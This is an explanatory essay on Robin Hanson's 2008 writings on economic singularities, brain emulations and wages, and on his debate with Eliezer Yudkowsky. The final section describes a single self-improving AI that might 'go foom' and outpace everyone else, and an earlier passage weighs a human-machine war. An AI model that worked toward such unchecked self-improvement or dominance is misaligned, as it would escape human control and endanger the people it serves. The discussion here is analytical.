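# Robin Hanson's 2008 essays "Economics of the Singularity" and "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier"

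## What are the two essays, and what do they infer from past growth?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published two essays about the long-run future in 2008. *Economics of the Singularity* appeared that June in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in a special report on "the singularity," the idea that some technology, usually machine intelligence, will one day change the world so fast that earlier trends stop being a guide. Hanson argues that the world economy has already jumped suddenly to faster growth at least twice, and that it could do so again if engineers learn to copy individual human brains into computers.

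*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) is the eighth chapter of *Year Million* (Atlas & Co.), an anthology edited by the science writer Damien Broderick in which fourteen writers imagine the world a million years from now. The science journalist John Horgan (2008), reviewing the book for the Wall Street Journal, called it "fascinating but oddly dispiriting". Hanson describes the outer edge of a wave of interstellar colonization, where he expects competition to leave the settlers with hard and frugal lives. He sees at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

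In November 2008 Hanson began a long public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote on the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single self-improving AI might outpace the rest of the world, and he doubted that past growth rates could rule this out.

Both essays start from the same history of growth, which is the main evidence in the Spectrum article, "Economics of the Singularity." The book chapter, "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier," covers it in one paragraph. Hanson argues there that if the economy may soon double every two weeks, nobody can foresee technology even a few doublings ahead. He therefore skips the whole period of fast growth and assumes that after a million years technology has hit hard limits and stopped improving.

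A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period, so its doubling time is constant. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7 percent a year. One that doubles every 900 years grows by less than a tenth of a percent a year, too little for anyone living in it to notice. A growth mode is a long era with a roughly steady doubling time. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a rapid switch from one growth mode to a much faster one.

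### Smooth growth and rare jumps

Hanson begins with a reason to expect economic growth without sudden jumps. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little, and further improvements to the same part add less and less. Computing power per dollar doubles every couple of years, yet someone typing in a word processor barely notices. Most gains are also small, and come more from the people who build and use things than from research laboratories. Many small gains add up to smooth growth, and the world economy, which has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, should improve most smoothly of all. Its growth can still speed up or slow down, because innovators use up the easy ideas while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once.

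The postwar record fits this picture. Hanson finds fairly steady growth between 1950 and 2003 in the world output estimates compiled by Angus Maddison, an economic historian at Groningen, with no acceleration that he can credit to a particular technology.

Over longer spans, the growth rate has changed sharply. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, estimated world output over the past 7,000 years. For most of that time it doubled about every 900 years. Then, within a few centuries, the doubling time fell towards 15 years, making growth 60 times faster. For the era before farming, Hanson uses population instead of output. About 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans in roughly 2 million years. That 400-fold rise is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which he rounds to 250,000. The farmers who appeared about 10,000 years ago multiplied some 250 times faster.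 Population can stand in for output in these periods because, according to DeLong (2026) in *WEEK 2* of his economic history course, better technology before 1500 led to more people and not to better lives.

Hanson reconciles the jumps with the smoothness by arguing that only an exceedingly small number of innovations change the growth rate, while nearly all, including fire, writing and computers, happen within a growth mode and leave its rate unchanged. He concedes that economists do not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, so the historical part of the argument rests on a pattern in the results, without an agreed cause. The pattern also includes the speed of the switches, each of which took less time than one doubling of the old mode. The switch to farming took a few millennia, compared with an earlier doubling time of a quarter of a million years, and the switch to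 industry took a few centuries, compared with 900 years.

Hanson adds two earlier eras and calls them very speculative. One is the growth of the universe from shortly after the big bang, for which he gives no doubling time. The other is the growth of animal brains, which matters more because the article's date for the next jump depends on it.

Hanson forecasts that if the next switch resembles the last two, growth will speed up by 60 to 250 times and the economy will double every week to every month. If the switch is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy will be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from the trend, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) explained to a puzzled reader that monthly doubling means "every month twice as much real stuff is produced". That is ridiculous by present standards,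 but so would the last fifty years have been by the standards of 1500. The economy doubled nine times under hunting and seven under farming, and it has doubled ten times so far under industry, so by that comparison a jump is overdue. Brains doubled 16 times, and Hanson says the same number of doublings under industry would put the next jump at around 2075.

The printed article is bolder than the draft Hanson submitted. Its opening reads, "I expect it to follow a societal discontinuity more dramatic than" the farming and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Hanson called this "a bit too boldly" put and reproduced his last draft, in which the economy "may follow a societal discontinuity just as dramatic". The draft better reflects what he thought the evidence supported. In the same post, he complained that the special report's contributors, except for Vernor Vinge, hardly engaged with one another.

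### Where "a week to a month" comes from

The article's arithmetic contains two errors. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives 91 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 22 days, so the range should be about three weeks to three months, not Hanson's week to a month. The date should be 2098 instead of 2075, because ten of the sixteen doublings have already passed and the remaining six, at 15 years each, take 90 years from 2008.

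The likely explanation is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper that Hanson first wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. It uses DeLong's estimates of world output, but replaces the oldest ones (forty-year-old speculations from a single source) with two newer population estimates based partly on genetic evidence. This gives 54 data points going back to 2 million BC. Hanson then looks for the combination of exponential curves that best fits them on a logarithmic scale.

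The simplest combination is a plain sum, in which each new economy grows up beside the old one and eventually dwarfs it. A sum makes every switch fairly sharp. To allow slower ones, Hanson joins an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A large *a* means that the new mode displaces the old one abruptly, and a small *a* means that the two complement each other and the transition is slow. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry.

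| Era | Doubling time, Spectrum article | Doubling time, working paper (CES fit) | Speed-up over the era before (CES fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | none given | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

In the last row's fit, the industrial switch is so slow that it reaches its midpoint only in 2020. The 15-year doubling time that economists observe is therefore a blend of the old mode and the new, and the new mode alone doubles every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the article's 60 and 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, close enough to "a week to a month". Dividing it by the working paper's speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which must be the source of the chapter's "every two weeks". The date follows from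 the same fit. Because growth is still speeding up, the remaining doublings take less than 15 years each, and the comparison with brains gives 2072. Hanson does not spell out this reasoning in the 2008 essays, so it remains a reconstruction, but the numbers fit well.

The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of formula. The plain sum needs a fourth curve to match the data, but then fits almost as well as the CES version, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. But it has no hidden 6.3-year mode. Its candidates for the next doubling time are roughly 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years, and its brain comparison points to 2162. Hanson announced the idea on a mailing list in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

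Hanson prefers the CES version, but it did worse than the plain sum when he refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The plain sum forecast 35-fold growth. The CES version forecast only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial midpoint at 2060. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable on timing than on growth rates.

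His wording also softened over the years. In the May 2000 revision, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear.

### How much can so few jumps show?

The working paper treats each speed-up as a new draw from the same distribution. If that is right and another jump is coming, the chance that it lands between two earlier draws is one in three. If the step from brains to hunting is counted as a third draw, the chance that the next one lands within the range of all three is one in two. So the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate", would miss half the time even if everything else in the model were right. The three past speed-ups are close together, which is suggestive but could be luck.

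The third number is the least reliable. Hanson built the brain series from the paleontologist Dale Russell's fossil estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together they imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson notes that this is not obviously growth in economic output. A different measure of life's progress would have given a different doubling time and date for the next jump.

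The data are also rough. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for a book on the long-run future, describes the method behind all six of its candidate population datasets as "educated guess-work". DeLong, whose series Hanson used, still introduces the longest-run figures to his students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list post, was alarmed to learn that DeLong had multiplied modern output by a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four to allow for better products since 1800. That factor is equivalent to two of the ten doublings that Hanson credits to industry. For the hunting era, the fit relies on a handful of points. The anthropologists whom Hanson follows, working largely from genetic evidence, claimed only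 that they could not reject steady exponential growth, which is much weaker than having observed it.

Hanson gives a partial answer on the early eras in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, where he points out that archaeological evidence could contradict his model. The model implies that growth quickened smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the full farming economy of 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behavior around 50,000 years ago, when many scholars thought one had occurred. He cites two finds that favor the gradual view: stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artifacts typical of much later sites. This is a fair test, and his model passes it, but so does its main rival.

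That rival is a single curve on which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, because more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets DeLong's own data this way, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Hanson had tried such a curve in the working paper and found that it had an average error of 10 percent and had output reaching infinity in 2004. But his preferred model has eight adjustable numbers (three doubling times, three levels and two values of *a*), and a more flexible model will nearly always fit better.

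The most careful single-curve model is in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. The model makes the growth rate of output proportional to output raised to a power. A power of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, and any power above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates the power at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. He also includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, like those of a plague or a war. The median date for infinite output is 2047, which he takes as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast.

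Roodman tested the model on a period where Hanson's view predicts it will do badly. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts, each of which used all the earlier data. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break from the earlier pattern. In a comment on a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He objected that Hanson had never stated a proper statistical model of the errors, without which "fits better" has no exact meaning, and that nobody had a compact theory that generates such episodes. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the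 past.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found almost no support in the premodern data for a smooth curve before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, one widely used set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph. His review gives Hanson only limited support. Garfinkel called the three exponentials the neatest alternative to the curve, but thought it more likely that growth in each early era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling, in which case there are no steady doubling times to compare. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that people should rely on their prior expectations because the data are bad, that continuous but noisy acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, and that three exponentials are a terrible fit for the years since 1500, which are the best measured.

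The evidence so far supports the industrial jump well, makes the farming jump plausible, and leaves the ratio between them close to guesswork. Whether growth follows jumps or a curve matters less for the broad conclusion than the long dispute suggests. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, observes that either pattern, if it continues, brings a dramatic acceleration this century, though he sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular schedule. Hanson's defense in the Spectrum article is similarly modest. He writes that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it is also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

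### Is growth speeding up now?

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's figures. That 19-year doubling time is longer than the 15 years in Hanson's article, and it fits poorly with the model behind the article. Under the model's CES formula, the growth rate at the midpoint of a switch is the average of the old mode's rate and the new one's, so the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years around 2020, and faster since. DeLong's allowance for quality, spread evenly over two centuries, would reduce the 19 years to about 16, which is still longer than the model predicts. If the hidden 6.3-year mode does not exist, the forecast of a two-week doubling time loses its basis, and the article's own ratios give three weeks to three months instead.

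In 2026 the world economy is growing by a few percent a year, and no jump of Hanson's kind is visible. This is only weak evidence that none will come in the next decade. In the working paper Hanson simulated a switch that first became noticeable in 2041. The relative increase in the growth rate that year was only 6 percent, as from 3.7 percent to 3.9 percent, and the year before it was less than 0.4 percent. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a change of that size. By 2047 the simulated economy was growing by a larger factor than in the whole period from 2 million BC to 2040.

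## Why would copied human brains speed up the economy, and who would gain?

A jump in growth as large as the one Hanson expects needs a cause that affects nearly the whole economy. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transportation and construction each make up only a small part of output, so even a large advance in one of them would barely raise the total. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson makes the same argument about radical nanotechnology, which would greatly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, a sector that was less than 10 percent of US output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the remaining third pays for labor indirectly, since corporate income largely reflects the earlier efforts of entrepreneurs. A cheap substitute for human workers would therefore change almost every industry at once.

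### Copying a brain without understanding it

In 2008, AI researchers disagreed about what was needed to reach human-level AI. Some expected it soon after computers matched the brain's processing power, and some hoped for a general theory of intelligence. Others, including the builders of Cyc, a database of common sense that had been under construction for 23 years, thought AI needed more knowledge. Hanson found these approaches interesting but unlikely to succeed soon. He guessed that the best chance within a century was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. He later called a person emulated this way an "em".

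Hanson explains the appeal with an analogy from old software in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer who wants an old program on a new computer can watch what it does and write an imitation. Or the programmer can make the new computer behave like the old one and run the program unchanged, without knowing how it works. Emulation would do the second with a mind. It has three requirements:

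- a scan that shows the location and type of every part of every neuron, including the synapses where neurons connect
- a model, for each type of part, of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones
- a computer fast and cheap enough to run all the models together

Hanson expected the scans and computers to be ready within a few decades. He thought the models might take longer, but saw no reason why the remaining types of brain parts should be harder to model than those already modeled.

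Hanson was right that models of brain cells would lag, but he was probably too optimistic about them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since 2008. Computing has advanced the most. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. Scanning is far behind. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. As for the models, nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its shape and wiring,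 and nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once.

A map of a brain's wiring leaves out much of what is needed to simulate it. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. People soon posted videos of the "fly" playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have to guess or fit these values when they build a simulation. The simplest published simulation uses identical settings for every neuron and still reproduces some simple behaviors, which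 is encouraging. But wiring drives behavior more directly in flies than in mammals, whose cortex depends more on learning.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 review, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. It estimates that a human project, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, is about a decade or more from even starting. The main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes another recent review, led by Ruohan Zhang, that also stresses the limits on measuring a living brain. Blue Brain, the simulation project that Hanson cited in 2008 as impressive progress, produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected, according to an essay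 on the 2025 review's website. Hanson's forecast of "within a century" is still possible, but his "few decades" for scanning now looks optimistic.

### A rising sea of machine tasks

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson has to explain why ems would be different. He pictures all the tasks in an economy as a landscape, where a task's height is the advantage humans have over machines at doing it. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines already do the tasks under water, and the sea rises as machines get cheaper or better.

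When machines take over more tasks, wages fall for the people who did those tasks. But different tasks are mostly complements, meaning that doing one well makes it more valuable to do the others well, so wages rise for people whose tasks machines have not taken over. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have usually been larger than the losses.

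That could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expects a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are ems, because an em would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. Once an em was cheap enough to replace one kind of office worker, it would be nearly cheap enough to replace most of the others. The first em might cost many billions of dollars, but an early copy might cost only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

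Growth would then speed up for three reasons, none of which requires machines to become smarter than people. First, factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of a worker would start to fall as fast as the cost of computing. Third, a faster-growing economy would use and study computers more, so computers would improve faster.

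The second reason is open to doubt. *Fish and microchips* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, points out that computing power has risen about a trillion-fold since the mid-1950s, while US total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) has less than doubled. Hanson would have to reply that computers have done only a small part of the work, and his growth model makes that reply precise.

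### The growth model

The model is in an older paper from 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output, Y:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson makes one big change by defining labor as the sum of human workers and machines that can fully replace them. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds any. When computers become cheap enough, investors build as many of these machines as will pay for themselves.

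If technology improves at rate *a*, population grows at rate *h* and computer prices fall at rate *p*, steady growth in the two periods is:

- before: (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)
- after: (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, growth is 4.3 percent a year before the change and 45 percent after it. The weight on falling computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27. This answers the doubt about microchips, because the same price fall counts more than 13 times as much once computers can do the work of people.

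| Version of the model | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| No machines that can replace people | 16 years |
| Machines can replace people in every job | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay exclusively human (labor exponent of 0.05) | 27 months |
| All three exponents 20 percent higher | under 6 months |

Falling computer prices cause nearly all of the speedup. If they stopped falling, the formula would give growth of only 4.3 percent a year with machine workers, the same rate Hanson started from. Making workers quickly does help, since the old economy would grow by 2.9 percent a year without falling prices, but the increase from 2.9 to 4.3 percent is smaller than the doubling or quadrupling he suggests in the magazine.

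None of these versions produces a doubling time close to the article's forecast of a week to a month. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, mainly because technology improves at a fixed rate however large the economy gets. When he lets it improve with experience instead, lowering the human labor exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate. Because such small changes affect the result so much, the model could be used to justify almost any fast growth rate. The economics supports a large acceleration if computers keep getting cheaper, but the forecast of weeks comes from the historical pattern.

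A second version assumes that people's advantage over machines varies by job, so machines take over jobs in order, starting where that advantage is smallest, instead of all at once. If the human advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile job than at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. In that time, output per person would more than double and human wages would fall by a quarter. The shift could therefore be fast even if the human advantage varies moderately between jobs.

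The paper also cites Hanson's work on past growth for a median prediction that the world economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one to two years, but that shift has not happened.

### Poor machines and rich owners

Once machine workers flood the labor market, competition ties human wages to machine wages. In the basic model, both fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, while the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. Wages stop falling only when they reach the cost of keeping a machine running, which is too little for a human to live on. In the article, that cost covers rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power and cooling, occasional spare parts and a network connection. Some human wages might still rise if rich people continued to want real humans to serve and entertain them.

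Income would go mostly to owners of land and of businesses that make, maintain or supply machines. Their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy, and Hanson thinks even a small part of it would let humans live comfortably. The economist Bryan Caplan, restating on Econlib a view he shares with Hanson, stresses that humans would consume far more than subsistence because they would own more than their labor. If ems count as people, most people would be poor, so whether this is a rich world or a poor one depends largely on whether they count.

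The ems would also be copies of very few originals. Training one em and copying it would cost much less than training a thousand, so investors would scan the most productive, flexible and cooperative humans and then copy whichever ems had the best record. If docile minds worked best, most ems might be copies of a few very docile people, with trillions of copies of each. Copying would make immortality possible in principle, but most ems could not afford to live forever or to have em children. Hanson still expects them to gossip, fall in love and make art.

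Hanson thinks a war between humans and machines is possible but unlikely. He argues that tall people don't plot to murder short people because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, so machines that are well integrated into the economy would have little reason to exterminate us. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because tall and short people need each other's work, whereas the machines in Hanson's scenario would hardly need ours. Humans would depend on the machines continuing to respect human property.

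Hanson thinks a ban on ems would create a huge black market unless it was harshly enforced worldwide, because cheap workers are so valuable. This argument is more convincing for copies than for the first em, since a government could watch a few projects that each cost billions much more easily than millions of copies that each cost thousands. Ems might end up as illegal workers, slaves, free tenants whom landlords could evict, or debtors whose creditors could repossess them, and Hanson argues that his main conclusions hold in each case.

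Hanson expanded the essays' ideas about copied human brains, or "ems", into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and many are short-lived copies made for a single task. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work largely in virtual reality, while humans live off their investments. The era might last only one or two calendar years, though it would feel like millennia to the ems.

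### Who would buy the output?

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thought the economics made no sense. In October 2009, in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, he argued that fast growth is incompatible with collapsing wages, because workers are also the customers. He said investment couldn't replace their lost spending, since businesses invest to meet future consumer demand, and that income from shares couldn't replace it either. Share prices depend on expected profits, so Ford called it circular for investors to expect rising share prices to give people the money that would create those profits.

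Hanson replied in *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously* that Ford had confused the price of capital with the income it earns. Somebody receives the income from whatever is produced, so if a smaller fraction goes to labor, a larger fraction must go to the owners of capital, who can spend or invest it. Ford had pointed out that nobody can sell forty cell phones to one rich person. Hanson answered that companies would make other things, because innovation is just as feasible for elite products as for mass products.

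Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, then turned to the transition and imagined how Hanson's four-year flood would unfold. In Ford's scenario, unemployment passes 15 percent and then 20, frightened families stop spending, and homeowners who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages. Ford wrote that how much the economy would produce matters more than how it would divide the income. Hanson conceded that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that disruption implies falling production. Ford pointed to the recession then under way, in which production had fallen.

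Hanson is right that, in the long run, an economy can grow while most of its income goes to owners, however unpleasant that may be. But Ford is right that the argument doesn't address a panic. Hanson's model can't settle the matter, because it assumes that new capital is available instantly and that people always work a fixed share of their hours, which rules out unemployment.

Hanson and Ford both saw that people who own nothing are a harder problem. Human incomes rise in Hanson's model if humans *as a group* keep a constant fraction of capital. But someone who starts with no capital gets no share of the boom. Ford wanted taxes to fund an income for most of the population. In *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, a review of Ford's 2015 book, Hanson objected that Ford's basic income would go only to the American poor.

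Hanson suggests a kind of insurance in *Robots took most jobs insurance*. A share in a global index fund would be split into two tickets. One delivers the share if, by some date, labor force participation drops from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years. The other delivers it if that never happens. Together the tickets always equal one share, so splitting it carries no risk. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second. If investors thought the collapse had a 5 percent chance, a worker might pay around five cents for each dollar of cover, or more if investors expected shares to rise sharply in that event. The scheme is clever and fairly cheap for people with steady wages, but it does little for people who can't afford the tickets or never hear of them.

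### Cheap labor without ems

Much of the argument applies to any machine that can do most jobs and gets cheaper as computers do. Such a machine would lead to the same growth equation, the same pressure on wages and the same gains for owners. The parts that depend on emulation are the human-like society, the selection of docile originals and the main reason to expect a wide plateau, meaning that machines become able to do many jobs at about the same time. An AI that is not a copy of a person can be brilliant at one task and poor at another, in which case machines would take over jobs more unevenly.

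When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that brain emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. That guess now looks wrong, because language models do paid office work in 2026 and nobody has emulated a fly's brain.

AI has not flooded the labor market so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, who runs economic research at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. In August the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), though he thought entry-level jobs would probably suffer. Transformer's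 *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites some evidence of that, a Stanford finding that early-career jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined by 13 percent. Human resources executives similarly told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that where AI can automate many tasks, companies merge roles and avoid hiring, which is easier to miss than layoffs.

How reassuring this is depends on whether many of the remaining jobs are about equally hard to automate, which in Hanson's picture would make them a plateau that floods all at once. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* warns that the relationship between automation and employment could be highly non-linear, because earlier technologies automated only some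 human skills and left people the rest. The relationship is also non-linear in Hanson's picture. Most people still have jobs just before a plateau floods, and their wages may be rising, so we can't use high employment to judge whether a plateau lies ahead. A better warning sign would be wages falling across many occupations while output per person rose unusually fast.

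## Would AI growth follow the old pattern, or could one project outgrow the world?

In Hanson's scenario, many firms copy, rent and improve machine workers, so fast growth happens across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought it might happen inside a single AI, which would use each improvement in its design to make further improvements and outpace everyone else. He and Hanson called such a rise "foom". They argued about it briefly in June 2008 and at much greater length that November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with contributions from the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

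### Does a new cause break the old curves?

Yudkowsky's June post describes evolution and human thought as "optimization processes", which find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. He separates each process from the things it designs. Evolution produced cats, for example, but cats did not change how evolution works, and people invented farming, science and industry with much the same brain. A few designs did improve the process that produced them, such as sex, which changed how evolution searches, and science, which changed how people think. Yudkowsky thought everything went faster after each of these.

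An AI that could rewrite its own code would be both designer and design. Yudkowsky compared this to a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the laborer walks at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, it grows exponentially. Human progress was already accelerating although the designers barely changed, so he expected much steeper growth once progress also improved the designer. Below some threshold, an AI would be no more able to improve itself than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Above it, the AI would "go foom", meaning that its abilities would grow explosively as it improved itself.

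Yudkowsky therefore objected that Hanson's forecast gives the same doubling time whatever the next big innovation turns out to be. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, but not that an AI thinking millions of times faster than people would be limited to a doubling time of one month. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, covering all the possible causes together, and that he was unsure which innovations would bring which rates. His reply is consistent, but it means that anyone who learns what the next innovation is should revise the forecast.

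Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If improvements to the designer matter most, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything since, and writing and science should explain the later jumps in growth. But the jumps to hunting, farming and industry look similar in size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking came and went in many places without causing an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

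Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into the theory, and that he had not been thinking about farming when he wrote the post. He later added that population and output are poor measures of progress in design. For example, a new kind of wolf that burns 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, Yudkowsky needed other data to justify his confidence.

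Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, though it was limited. A theory that the record of growth can't contradict gets no support from that record either. But his test weakens only a ranking of past innovations. It can't assess the claim that a designer able to redesign itself would be something new, because history contains no such case. And since economists disagree about what caused the past jumps in growth, Hanson's series can't show that the same causes would still be at work.

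### How surprised should Hanson be?

In his November post "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky explained when he would trust a trend. Engineers understand every part of a moon rocket well enough to calculate a result nobody has seen before. For a task that resembles many earlier ones, he recommended the outside view, which means looking up how similar cases went and ignoring the reasons this one seems special. But he thought the outside view fails when the underlying causes change, because people then argue about which past cases are similar. That leaves the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is much stronger on one side.

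His example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Human engineers produce that improvement, so if minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up. Yudkowsky would not say by how much, or whether the new curve would be exponential, only that he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down.

Hanson said he was using general concepts from the study of economic growth, not merely extending a line. In terms of those concepts, he wrote, the past jumps were alike in the ways that mattered. Yudkowsky answered that the choice of concept was the whole dispute. To apply the one word "singularity" to things as different as farming and an AI that redesigns itself, he wrote, was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson replied that everyone understands new things through concepts learned from old ones, and that thousands of researchers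 had spent decades testing the concepts he used.

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky also quoted the forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month and asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series didn't continue. Hanson answered "one or two bits of surprise", which means a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would stop. So he was less confident in the pattern than the Spectrum article suggests, though even a 50 to 75 percent chance that it continues is high given how few jumps it is based on.

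The same day, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10 percent. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, though Hanson expected emulations to come first and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. Both also expected very fast growth, with Hanson forecasting an economy that doubles every month. Their estimates differed mostly because they disagreed about whether the growth would be local, meaning confined to one project.

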